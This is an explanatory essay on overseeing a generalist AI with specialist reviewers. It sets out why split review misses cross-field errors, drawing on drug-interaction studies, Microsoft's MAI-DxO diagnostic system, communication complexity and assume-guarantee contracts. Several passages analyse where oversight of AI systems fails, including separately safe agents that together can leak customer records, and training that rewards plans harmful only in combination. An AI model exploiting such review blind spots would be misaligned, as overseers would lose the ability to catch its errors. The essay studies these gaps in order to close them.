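# Overseeing a Generalist AI with Specialist Reviewers

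## What does it mean for specialists to oversee a generalist AI?

Human oversight of AI depends on people who know a subject well enough to notice a system's mistakes. Some AI systems now produce answers that draw on several professional fields, such as a treatment plan for a patient with heart disease, diabetes and depression. Each person qualified to check such an answer usually knows only one of those fields. Medicine has long had a version of this problem, because hospitals divide one patient's care among many specialists. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, now face it too.

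A common combination of drugs shows the difficulty. A heart specialist prescribes a patient an ACE inhibitor, which lowers blood pressure by blocking production of the hormone angiotensin II. The patient's family doctor adds a diuretic, which makes the body shed salt and water. A rheumatologist then prescribes a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), such as ibuprofen or naproxen, for joint pain. Each drug is a standard choice for its complaint, but together the three can injure the kidneys.

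The kidney filters blood under pressure through tiny knots of vessels, each with one vessel leading in and one leading out. The diuretic lowers the volume of fluid in the body, so less blood reaches the kidney. The NSAID narrows the vessel leading in. Angiotensin II normally compensates by narrowing the vessel leading out, which keeps the pressure in the filter high enough, but the ACE inhibitor prevents this.

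Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers*, looked for the effect in the records of 487,372 UK general practice patients who took blood pressure drugs. Over an average of 5.9 years, 2,215 of them were admitted to hospital with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The researchers matched each of them with up to ten similar people who had no such injury, and compared the drugs the two groups were taking. They counted ACE inhibitors together with angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs), which block the same hormone at a later step. A rate ratio of 1 means that adding the NSAID made no difference.

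| Drugs taken | Compared with | Rate ratio for kidney injury | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diuretic and NSAID | Diuretic alone | 1.02 | 0.81 to 1.28 |
| ACE inhibitor or ARB, and NSAID | ACE inhibitor or ARB alone | 0.89 | 0.69 to 1.15 |
| All three | Diuretic and ACE inhibitor or ARB | 1.31 | 1.12 to 1.53 |

Adding the painkiller to either blood pressure drug alone was not associated with a detectable rise in kidney injury. Adding it to both was associated with a 31% rise overall and an 82% rise in the first 30 days. After 90 days, the excess had disappeared. The absolute risk was low. Across the whole cohort, about seven people in 10,000 had such an injury each year.

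The result is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The study has no rate ratio for the remaining pair, the diuretic with the ACE inhibitor, because that pair served only as the baseline for the three-drug combination. The figures for the other pairs don't rule out some harm, especially early on. In the first 30 days, the estimate for a diuretic with an NSAID was 1.46, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.24. *Triple mix of blood pressure drugs and painkillers linked to kidney problems* (Medical Xpress, 2013) quotes an editorial that accompanied the study as saying that "the jury is still out" on the safety of the pairs. Among the 262 patients whose injury required dialysis, the excess for all three drugs was small and statistically uncertain. Lapi and colleagues also excluded people with rheumatoid arthritis, so the rheumatologist in the example does not come from their data.

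Newer studies point to different conclusions. In a nationwide cohort, *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* found a kidney injury rate of 20.0 per 1,000 person-years with all three drugs, roughly double the 9.6 without the NSAID. *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, a Japanese study that compared different periods for the same patients, found about the same risk with all three drugs as with only a diuretic and an NSAID (a ratio of 1.01). By those figures, the ACE inhibitor adds little risk, and any harmful interaction is between the diuretic and the NSAID. In the example, different doctors prescribe those two drugs, so the difficulty for review remains, although it now involves two of the prescribers rather than all three.

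### Errors within a field and errors between fields

Now suppose an AI system, rather than three doctors, writes the whole plan. It is then a *generalist AI*, a system that combines knowledge from several professional fields in a single answer. A hospital might send the line about the ACE inhibitor to a cardiologist and the line about the NSAID to a rheumatologist. Each is a *specialist reviewer*, a person competent to judge the part of an answer that lies in one field. If every reviewer checks one part and nobody is assigned to check the whole, the arrangement is *split review*.

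Split review works well for some mistakes. If the plan set the dose of the ACE inhibitor ten times too high, the cardiologist would see it without knowing anything about the patient's joints. That is a *within-field error*, one that a single competent specialist could recognise from the part they are reviewing. The three-drug plan contains a *cross-field error*, which exists only in the combination of parts that are each acceptable by the standards of their own field. Both reviewers can therefore approve the plan without making any mistake in their own review.

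Whether a mistake is a within-field or cross-field error depends partly on how the hospital divides the work. A kidney specialist who received the full list of drugs could recognise the danger at once, since doctors have called the combination the "triple whammy" for more than two decades. For that reviewer, it would be a within-field error. An organisation can therefore turn some cross-field errors into within-field ones by dividing the work differently, provided it knows beforehand which combinations are dangerous. It can also appoint an *integrator*, a person or system that checks how the parts fit together. A pharmacist who reviews everything a patient takes does this for drugs.

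The evidence from medicine bears more directly on how well divided reviewers detect cross-field errors than on how often an AI will make them. In the clinic, three people wrote the prescriptions separately, perhaps months apart, so dividing the work helped cause the error as well as hide it. A generalist AI writes the whole plan itself and may well know about the interaction, so it could make fewer cross-field errors than a group of doctors who rarely speak to one another.

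### What a reviewer may lack

A reviewer who approves the three-drug plan may do so for any of several reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

The reviewer may lack information. A rheumatologist who sees only the prescription for the joints cannot know that the patient also takes a diuretic, even if the rheumatologist knows a lot about kidneys. Showing every reviewer the full plan solves this. Doing so takes almost no effort when the plan is an AI's written answer, but it is harder in a hospital, where the facts about a patient may be spread across several record systems and several people's memories.

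A reviewer who can see the whole plan may still lack the knowledge to interpret it. A rheumatologist may know the name and dose of every drug, for example, but not what happens to the pressure in the kidney's filter when the patient takes all three. Giving the reviewer more to read will not help, but training, a colleague from another field, or an AI assistant that points out possible interactions might.

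Specialists may have all the information and knowledge they need to catch a problem, yet none of them may be responsible for acting on it. Suppose the cardiologist and the rheumatologist both see the full list and know about the triple whammy. Each may assume that the other, or the family doctor, has weighed the risk and accepted it. Each may also feel that it is not their place to cancel a colleague's prescription. The plan then goes through, even though anyone involved could have stopped it. To prevent this, the organisation must make someone explicitly responsible for the combination and give them the authority to change it.

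These shortages can occur together, and fixing one may only expose another. A hospital that gives all its reviewers access to the full answer has fixed the lack of information. If it then counts three signatures as three checks of the whole answer, it assumes that each reviewer also knew enough to check all of it and accepted responsibility for doing so.

### What the review is for

AI researchers treat this as a problem of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that human supervisors cannot fully evaluate alone. The proposals include having a second AI criticise the first one's answer, having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and breaking a large task into pieces small enough for people to check. Much of this research concerns tasks that are too deep for the supervisor, such as a proof that no available mathematician can follow. The three-drug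 plan is hard to review because of its breadth. Some human expert understands each part of it, and some expert understands the interaction, but the assigned reviewers may not have all of that expertise among them. Of these proposals, breaking the task into pieces helps least here if the pieces are divided by profession, because split review already divides the task that way.

How much a missed cross-field error matters depends on what the organisation wants from its reviewers.

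The specialists may be approving individual answers before anyone acts on them. In that case every missed error matters, because a patient who receives a harmful plan is not helped by the reviewers' good record on other plans.

They may instead be estimating a system's accuracy from a sample of its answers. They can correct that estimate for missed errors if they know how often errors are missed. Suppose that 8% of a system's answers contain one error each, half of them within a field and half across fields. Suppose also that the *catch rate*, the share of errors of a given kind that review detects, is 90% for within-field errors and 10% for cross-field errors. Reviewers who raise no false alarms will then find errors in 3.6% plus 0.4% of the answers, and so report an error rate of 4%, half the true figure. Anyone who knew both catch rates could correct the report, but measuring the catch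 rate for cross-field errors requires an independent way of finding them, which split review does not provide.

Or developers may use the reviewers' verdicts to train the system to produce more of the kind of answer that reviewers approve. Random mistakes in the verdicts tend to average out over many examples, but consistent blind spots do not. If reviewers approve plans that are sound in every part but harmful in combination, training rewards those plans as much as good ones, so the verdicts do not train the system to handle interactions between fields better.

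### A generalist system in practice: MAI-DxO

Systems with this breadth already exist. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which works through a patient's case step by step to reach a diagnosis. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the test they built for it. The system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it may ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A program called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and returns the real test result, or an invented but realistic one if the file contains none. Once the system commits, a judge program scores its diagnosis against the true one on a five-point scale and counts a four or a five as correct. The test also adds up the estimated cost of everything the system ordered.

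The researchers adapted 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and, for more ordinary cases, 325 admissions from an emergency department's records, according to the study's summary as quoted in ummid.com's *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinicians, with one language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, playing every role. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (DoNews, 2026) lists five. One simulated doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks up to three tests per round. A third looks for evidence against the panel's current view, a fourth watches costs and can veto an expensive test of little value, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions. The roles divide up the process of diagnosis rather than medical specialties such as cardiology and neurology. Microsoft AI's *The Path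 to Medical Superintelligence*, which introduced an earlier version, likewise described physicians "with diverse diagnostic approaches". A hospital therefore could not simply assign each of its specialists to check a counterpart on the panel.

One case that DoNews retells from the study shows how breadth helps when a neurologist, a dentist and a surgeon would each have part of the answer. A patient had suffered for months from falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 without the panel focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and settled on a combination of factors that missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with two other facts in the patient's history, a gastric bypass operation and a diet with very little fruit. It suggested scurvy, which a blood test for vitamin C confirmed.

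MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases, compared with 36.1% for the physicians in the study. On the emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the physicians who scored 36% could use textbooks and online references, and that physicians without them scored 22%. A version of the system tuned to save money still scored 81% on the journal cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems that Microsoft compared it with. Those costs were calculated from simulated test orders.

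The study compared the AI with generalist physicians working alone, not with a panel of specialists. *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") (박, 2026) reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. The scores therefore show a large advantage over a single generalist, but they do not show how a well-chosen group of specialists would have done.

The study also didn't test whether specialists could review the system's output. Its judge program compared each answer with the true diagnosis, but a reviewer in a hospital would have to decide from the case itself whether the system was right. For a diagnosis, this may be easier than the physicians' low scores suggest, because checking a proposed answer can be much easier than finding it. Once someone has suggested scurvy, for example, a single blood test can show whether the patient has it. A treatment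 plan is harder to check because no single test will show that ten prescriptions are safe together, and the harm from a bad combination may appear only after the patient has started taking it.

Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. This comparison will measure how often the physicians and the system agree, but forming an independent opinion is a different task from checking the system's answer for mistakes.

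## Which errors can separate reviewers miss even when each is right?

A simple model shows which errors escape split review, and why better specialists do not stop them.

### A model with two parts

We can write an answer as a pair (*a*, *b*), with *a* in one field and *b* in another. One reviewer passes or fails *a*, another passes or fails *b*, and the organisation accepts the answer if both parts pass. Neither verdict depends on the other part. The reviewers may still see the whole answer. For example, the model covers a rheumatologist who reads the full treatment plan but can judge only the joint treatment.

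Take a simplified version of the three-drug case, with two possible treatments for blood pressure and two possible painkillers.

| | Paracetamol | NSAID |
|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor with diuretic | Safe | Harmful |
| Another blood pressure drug | Safe | Safe |

Some patients should get the ACE inhibitor and diuretic with paracetamol, so the cardiologist has to approve those two drugs. Others should get a different blood pressure drug with an NSAID, so the rheumatologist has to approve the NSAID. Together, these approvals also let through the harmful combination of all three drugs.

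The same thing happens with any answer in two parts. If the reviewers accept (*a*₁, *b*₁) and (*a*₂, *b*₂), they also accept (*a*₁, *b*₂) and (*a*₂, *b*₁). Mathematicians call a set that contains every pairing of certain *a*'s with certain *b*'s a *rectangle*. The safe plans in the table do not form a rectangle, so separate reviewers must either accept a harmful plan or reject a safe one. For example, the rheumatologist could protect the kidneys by refusing every NSAID, but that would deny the drugs to patients who could take them safely. Without such blanket refusals, passing every check rules out only the faults that are visible in a single part.

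Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a version of this for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires two capabilities, and each of two agents has one of them. For example, one agent can read customer records and the other can send email outside the company. Neither can leak the records alone, so both pass a safety check, but together they can. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, likewise conclude that agents proven safe alone can be unsafe in a group. Spera does not present the mathematics as new, and notes that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades. Of 900 recorded runs from public tests of tool use, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most of these steps may be harmless, so the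 figure does not measure how often a combination is dangerous.

### Errors that leave no clue in any part

In the three-drug plan, each reviewer can see a clue to the harm. A rheumatologist who sees an NSAID knows that one drug in the harmful combination is present, and could ask about the others. Some errors leave no such clue.

A plan for robotic surgery on one of a patient's two kidneys can swap left and right in three places. The scan may show the body as a mirror image, the patient's position on the table may swap the sides, and so may the robot's coordinates. Each choice is acceptable in its own field. Two swaps cancel out, so the robot operates on the wrong kidney exactly when the number of swaps is odd.

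This is an example of *parity*, the property of being odd or even. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if part *i* contains a swap and 0 if it does not. An answer with *k* parts is wrong when *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₖ is odd. Suppose that each part independently has a one-half chance of containing a swap. The chance of an error is then also one half. It stays at one half after a reviewer finds a swap in one part, because the number of swaps in the other parts is equally likely to be odd or even. Even if all the reviewers but one pool what they know, such as nine specialists on a ten-part answer, they can do no better than chance, because the last part can still make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

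That result depends on the even odds. If the last part contained a swap only 1% of the time, the nine could predict the outcome with 99% accuracy. Drug interactions also tend to be easier to predict from partial information than parity, because the harm appears when several features occur together. Suppose an error needs three features, each present half the time and independent of the others. The chance of an error is then one in eight. It rises to one in four for a reviewer who sees that one feature is present, and to one in two for a pair who see that two are. A reviewer who sees that a feature is absent can rule the error out. Parity is therefore the worst case for partial knowledge, and an organisation should not assume that most cross-field errors behave like it.

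### How many combinations there are to check

An organisation could ask people to review combinations of fields as well as single fields, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten fields give 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 groups of four.

How many of these errors matter depends on how many conditions usually have to coincide to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) collected studies that counted the conditions needed to trigger each software failure. One study covered 15 years of US medical device recalls. Of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 109 had records detailed enough to analyse. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws in those 109. Only three recalls involved more than two conditions, and the most complex involved four.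 In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

Testing pairs is not always enough. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency where much of this research was done, recommends testing combinations of up to four to six factors for strong assurance. Kuhn and colleagues describe tests of planning software for a NASA spacecraft. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether the planner reached a correct plan, but only about half of those in its engine and interface.

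These figures apply only loosely to professional fields, because a condition in this research is a software setting, and one specialist may understand two settings. The 233 recalls without enough detail may also have included more complicated failures. But if professional errors follow a similar pattern, checking the 45 pairs of fields would catch most of them. A reviewer competent in four of the ten fields covers six pairs. Nine such reviewers could cover all 45 if their fields overlapped in the right way, but finding people with that breadth is difficult.

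### Where extra effort catches more errors

Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how many errors of each kind there are and how many the reviewers already catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a set of answers contains 80 within-field errors and 20 cross-field errors. As in the earlier example, reviewers catch 90% of the within-field errors and 10% of the cross-field errors. The organisation can improve one rate or the other.

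| | Within-field errors caught | Cross-field errors caught | Total caught | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 72 | 2 | 74 | 26 |
| Within-field catch rate raised to 99% | 79.2 | 2 | 81.2 | 18.8 |
| Cross-field catch rate raised to 50% | 72 | 10 | 82 | 18 |

At the starting point, cross-field errors make up a fifth of all errors but 18 of the 26 that review misses. Raising the within-field catch rate to 99% would eliminate nine-tenths of the specialists' misses, but review would still catch slightly fewer errors than if the cross-field rate rose to only 50%. Even if specialists caught every within-field error, review would catch 82 errors in total, the same number as with the 50% cross-field rate.

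Raising the within-field rate by one percentage point catches 0.8 more errors, while raising the cross-field rate by one point catches only 0.2. The cross-field check comes out ahead here because its rate has much more room to improve, which will not always be true. The comparison ignores the resources each improvement requires and treats all errors as equally harmful.

At these catch rates, cross-field errors make up most of what review misses whenever they are more than a tenth of all errors. A generalist AI that knows the common interactions between fields might fall below that level. If only 5 of its 100 errors were cross-field, review would miss 9.5 within-field errors and 4.5 cross-field ones, and it would make sense to spend on better specialists first.

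### What reviewers can repair by talking

So far the reviewers have not spoken to each other. *Communication complexity*, a branch of computer science, studies how much they would need to say, measured as the number of bits (yes-or-no answers) that two parties must exchange to settle a question about their combined information. Each party can do unlimited calculation alone, and none of it is counted.

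For the three-drug plan, one bit is enough. The cardiologist tells the rheumatologist whether the patient takes both an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic, and the rheumatologist approves an NSAID only if the answer is no. *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Communication Complexity of Gap-Hamming-Distance* (2010) gives the general rule that if two parties exchange *c* bits by a fixed procedure, the cases in which they reach a given verdict form at most 2ᶜ rectangles. With no exchange they can accept only one rectangle, but with one bit they can accept two, which exactly cover the safe plans in the earlier table. One bit per handoff is also enough for parity. Each reviewer tells the next whether the count of swaps so far is odd or even, and the last one knows whether the plan is right.

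Reviewers can settle other questions with little communication if they accept a small chance of error. Suppose two reviewers want to confirm that their copies of a patient's file are identical. To be certain, one of them would have to send the equivalent of the whole file. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes a test that needs only two bits. Both reviewers use the same two random strings of zeros and ones, each as long as the file. For each string, they count the ones in their own copy at the positions where the string also has a one, and note whether the count is odd or even. One reviewer sends the two results and the other compares them. Identical copies always pass, while copies that differ have a 50% chance of matching on each string and so a 25% chance of passing. Repeating the test ten times with new random strings takes 20 bits and reduces the chance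 of a false match to less than one in a million.

No such shortcut exists for *set disjointness*, the question of whether two lists have any item in common. In a treatment plan, each specialist might list the organs and enzymes that their drugs strain, and any item on both lists would be a warning. If the lists draw on *n* possible items, the number of bits the specialists have to exchange grows in proportion to *n*. Razborov proved that this holds even if they use random tests and accept some errors, a result that *Rectangle Size Bounds and Threshold Covers in Communication Complexity* restates. A reviewer who already knows about an overlap can simply name the item, which takes about ten bits if there are 1,000 possible items. But each time reviewers approve a plan, they need to establish that there is no overlap, which requires the much longer exchange.

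This bound describes the hardest cases. According to *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (2026), the communication needed falls to roughly the square root of *n* if the two lists are statistically independent and the parties tolerate a small error rate. But a generalist AI writes both parts of a plan for the same patient, so the lists probably won't be independent.

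Sending raw bits also takes a computer almost no time, since a yes or no for each of 1,000 items fits in 125 bytes. For human reviewers, a short summary such as "no concerns from cardiology" cannot replace the full list. Someone has to write the list and someone has to compare it. The mathematical result depends on the assumption that each specialist knows what to put on the list and that colleagues pass on what they know.

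The AI could do some of this work, even if nobody trusts it. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) explains how. In a network where checkers can see only their immediate neighbours, a checker in the middle of a long line sees two neighbours, as does every checker in a closed ring, so the checkers cannot tell whether they are in a line or a ring. An outsider can help by giving each checker a number, supposedly their distance from one end of the line. Each checker confirms that one neighbour's number is lower by one and that the other neighbour's, if there is one, is higher by one. The checker numbered zero instead confirms that they have only one neighbour. In a ring, at least one checker's test will fail, whatever numbers the outsider gives them.

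The same method works for totals. Several painkillers and cold remedies contain paracetamol, so a patient can exceed the safe daily amount even if they take each product within its own limit. An AI could write a running total of paracetamol next to each part of its plan. Each reviewer would check the amount in their part and confirm that it was added correctly to the previous total. The last reviewer would also compare the final total with the safe daily amount. If the AI got a total wrong, at least one reviewer could see the mistake without knowing the other fields.

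Not every property has a certificate this short. Feuilloley reports that some need labels almost as large as a map of the entire network. Set disjointness also still requires a lot of communication, even with an outsider's help. One method works for every property. Each checker gets the complete map, confirms that it matches what they can see, and works out the answer alone. An organisation can do the equivalent by showing every reviewer the full plan, but this works only if each reviewer can interpret all of it.

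### Letting logic supply the conclusion

Reviewers could also avoid the discussion by agreeing on a rule for combining their verdicts. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied how groups can do this without contradicting themselves. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005) gives the example of three experts reporting on air pollution in a city. They vote on whether the average level of fine particles exceeds a threshold, whether exceeding it would significantly raise residents' risk of respiratory disease, and whether residents do face that increased risk.

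| | Level exceeds threshold | Such a level would raise the risk | Residents face a raised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements for every possible set of individual opinions if it gives all members equal weight, decides each question only from the votes on that question, and treats all questions alike.

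The *distributed premise-based procedure* avoids the contradiction by giving up equal weight and equal treatment. Members vote only on the premises they specialise in, and the group then deduces the conclusion from the results. In the pollution case, experts in air measurement would decide the particle level, experts in physiology would decide its effect on health, and nobody would vote on the conclusion.

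When specialists divide the premises among themselves, fewer people vote on each one, but their greater expertise can easily make up for it. List compares 50 people who all judge two premises with two specialist groups of 25. If the generalists are each right 60% of the time, the specialists do better as a group when each is right slightly more than 63.9% of the time. This threshold rises with the number of premises and the reliability of the generalists. With 52 people, four premises and generalists who are right 75% of the time, the specialists must be right about 91% of the time. These calculations assume independent judgements and a majority vote within each group. Split review often has only one reviewer per part, so no majority can correct an individual's mistake. If ten independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, all ten verdicts will be right only 35% of the time.

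A more basic weakness of the procedure for cross-field errors is the rule that connects the premises to the conclusion. In the pollution example, that rule is one of the premises, and a physiologist can judge it. But for the general case, List stipulates that the conclusion is true if and only if all the premises are. Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* also begins with an idealised case in which the connection is "agreed on all sides".

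A treatment plan is safe only if each part is acceptable and the treatments are safe together. The cardiologist correctly judges the heart treatment acceptable, and the rheumatologist correctly judges the joint treatment acceptable. Under the obvious rule that a plan is safe if each part is acceptable, the plan would pass, even though the three drugs are not safe together. Neither specialist has judged the combination, because it belongs to neither field.

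Adding more specialists does not help. In List's model, the group's chance of reaching the right conclusion approaches certainty as the group grows, because larger groups judge the premises more reliably and the rule is correct by assumption. If the rule omits *c*, a larger group becomes more certain to approve the harmful plan. The organisation can fix this by adding *c* to the list of premises and assigning it to someone, perhaps a pharmacist or a kidney specialist, but only if it knows that *c* belongs on the list.

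### Writing down what each part assumes

Engineers who verify software can add such premises to the list by using *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each check of a component includes a statement of what the component needs from everything around it. Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu describe the simplest form. An engineer first shows that component *M* guarantees property *P* in any system that satisfies assumption *A*, and then that the rest of the system satisfies *A*. The complete system therefore has property *P*, although nobody has examined it as a whole.

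*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to an AI agent that issues refunds. The agent guarantees that it will never refund more than the authorised amount, assuming that a separate service supplies valid information about what the company has authorised. If the company has authorised $50 but the service reports $500, the agent can refund $400 and still keep its guarantee. A test of the agent alone would find nothing wrong, but someone can find the mistake by checking whether the service meets the written assumption.

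The specialists who review a treatment plan could work in the same way.

| Part of the plan | What the reviewer approves | What the approval assumes about the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | ACE inhibitor with diuretic | They contain no NSAID |
| Joints | Naproxen | They do not combine an ACE inhibitor with a diuretic |

Anyone who knows that naproxen is an NSAID will find the conflict by comparing the assumptions with the plan. Either assumption is enough to reveal it, so only one of the two specialists needs to know about the interaction. In ordinary split review, a cardiologist who knows about it may approve the heart treatment but have nowhere to record the condition attached to that approval. A plan with ten parts requires 90 comparisons, because each part's assumptions must be checked against the other nine parts. Most of these comparisons are clerical, and software could do many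 of them.

Each reviewer's assumptions have to be about the plan itself, not about what another reviewer has checked. If the cardiologist assumes that the rheumatologist has checked the kidneys, and the rheumatologist assumes that the cardiologist has, their statements are consistent but neither has checked the kidneys. Engineers sometimes rely on circular assumptions, but they need a careful theory to make the reasoning sound. *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning* verifies a three-stage computer processor by splitting the work into one task per stage, and its method allows each component's proof to assume that the others behave correctly. One common way to make such reasoning sound is to order the argument in time, so that each component's correct behaviour at one step depends only on what the others did at earlier steps. The doctors' assumptions have no such order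 because each doctor relies on the other to have done the check.

In engineering, too, the assumptions that cause trouble are often the ones nobody wrote down. Different teams usually handle different aspects of a complex product, such as its safety and its energy use, and nobody can check a hidden assumption against the actual properties of the other parts (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018). *Contracts for System Design* traces repeated rework between manufacturers and suppliers to incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a component will operate, including interference through shared resources. The kidneys are such a shared resource for the three drugs. The paper also reports that industrial partners in a European project praised contracts for improving the quality of requirements, but this is the users' opinion, not a measured catch rate.

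The use of assume-guarantee contracts for AI systems is still at an early stage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no general method for deriving the safety of a group of AI agents from proofs about its members. It lists adapting these contracts to language models as an open problem, because the same model can respond differently to the same request. This variability is a serious obstacle to certifying a system in advance, but it matters less when specialists review a single written answer, because the answer stays the same while they examine it.

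Written assumptions also make revisions easier to review. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how engineers can reuse the arguments for unchanged modules and trace a change to the contracts that depend on it, though they must still check that each combination is compatible. If a doctor replaced the naproxen with paracetamol, the cardiologist would not need to review the heart treatment again. Someone would only need to check the new drug against the assumptions already on file, and its own assumptions against the rest of the plan.

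None of this helps with an interaction that no reviewer knows about. If neither the cardiologist nor the rheumatologist knows the danger of combining NSAIDs with ACE inhibitors, the cardiologist will not write "no NSAID" next to the ACE inhibitor, and the comparison will show no conflict.

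## What gets lost when patients move between specialists?

A written assumption protects a patient only if it reaches the other doctors and one of them acts on it. Doctors exchange much of this information through the *referral*, a request that a clinician in another specialty assess or treat part of a patient's problem. Unlike at a change of shift, when one doctor takes over from another, both doctors may keep treating the patient after a referral, so information has to travel in both directions. *Dropping the Baton* (Mehrotra, Forrest and Lin, 2011) reports that more than a third of patients in the United States are referred to a specialist each year.

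### The steps of a referral

Suppose a patient with diabetes has taken the drug metformin for ten years and now has numb feet. Diabetes often damages the nerves in the feet. But metformin can also lower vitamin B12 levels, and a B12 shortage causes similar numbness that needs different treatment. The family doctor refers the patient to a neurologist.

When referring a patient, the family doctor has to ask the specialist a clear question. A referral that says only "Numb feet, please assess" leaves the neurologist to guess whether the doctor wants a diagnosis, a particular test or help with the symptoms. According to *Tools to Improve Referrals From Primary Care to Specialty Care*, unclear questions and incomplete histories are common and can lead to delayed, duplicated or incomplete evaluations.

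A referral has to include the patient's history as well as the question. If it mentions the diabetes but not the metformin, the neurologist lacks the clue that points to B12 deficiency. Specialists can catch some of these gaps early. In the electronic system that *Towards successful coordination of electronic health record based-referrals* describes, they check whether each request is appropriate, urgent and complete before they see the patient. The neurologist can also ask the patient what drugs they take, since the patient is often the only person who attends every appointment.

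The specialist may then answer a narrower question than the one that matters. A neurologist asked whether a patient's numbness comes from nerve damage can correctly answer yes without looking for what caused the damage. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the referring doctor and the specialist often disagree about the specialist's role. One may expect a single opinion while the other expects the specialist to stay involved.

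Suppose the neurologist does think of B12 and recommends a blood test. The advice has to get back to the family doctor, and then someone has to order the test, read the result and change the treatment. Family doctors often do not know what the specialist recommended, or even whether the patient went, so they cannot notice when nobody has followed the advice.

### How often the information arrives

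In *Referral and Consultation Communication Between Primary Care and Specialist Physicians*, O'Malley and Reschovsky (2011) analysed a 2008 national survey of 4,720 US physicians. The table shows the share who said they sent or received information "always" or "most of the time".

| Information | Senders who usually send it | Recipients who usually receive it |
|---|---|---|
| History and reason for referral, from primary care doctor to specialist | 69.3% | 34.8% |
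| Results and advice, from specialist to primary care doctor | 80.6% | 62.2% |

These figures count doctors rather than letters, and the survey did not match specialists with the doctors who had referred patients to them, so the figures can't show that half of all histories disappear on the way. O'Malley and Reschovsky suggest that some doctors may have overstated how much they send or understated how much they receive. Specialists may also have included patients who came without a referral, and some letters may have arrived late or never reached the patient's file. The survey also asked specialists whether they sent their results, but asked primary care doctors whether they received "useful" information, so a letter that arrived but did not help could count as sent and not received.

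Whatever the true rate of loss, the two groups have different impressions of how well they communicate, and a doctor who believes the history has arrived has no reason to send it again.

Of the working conditions in the survey, having enough time with patients was most strongly linked to good communication. Among specialists who strongly agreed that they had enough time, 41.5% usually received the history, compared with 28.3% of those who disagreed. Even among the specialists who made the most use of electronic records, only 40.8% usually received the history.

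A formal requirement may not be enough either. *Implementing coordinated ambulatory cardiology care in southern Germany* examined a programme that expected family doctors to send a letter with every referral to a cardiologist. 60.0% of the family doctors rated how often they sent the letter at 3 or below on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (always), and another 17.1% did not know that the letter existed.

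Surveys of this kind record doctors' impressions of their habits. *Information exchange among physicians caring for the same patient in the community* (van Walraven, Taljaard and colleagues, 2008) instead followed 3,250 patients for up to six months after they left hospital in Ontario. The researchers asked each patient's doctors which of the patient's earlier visits to other doctors they had information about. They then paired each visit with every earlier visit to a different doctor. In 7,711 of the 34,969 pairs (22.0%), the later doctor had information about the earlier visit.

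Family doctors received much more information than they passed on. They had information about 32% of earlier visits, compared with 13% for specialists. But when the earlier visit was to a family doctor, the next doctor knew about it only 8% of the time, compared with 30% when it was to a specialist. The family doctor is often the closest thing a patient has to someone who brings all their care together, so the other doctors lack information from the person with the widest view.

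The 22% figure is low partly because the researchers counted every earlier visit without asking whether information from it was necessary or useful at the later one. They also relied partly on doctors' memories. Two earlier studies reported much smaller losses, with information missing at 14% and 32% of visits. But doctors in those studies reported only missing information that they knew existed, so the counts left out visits they had never heard about.

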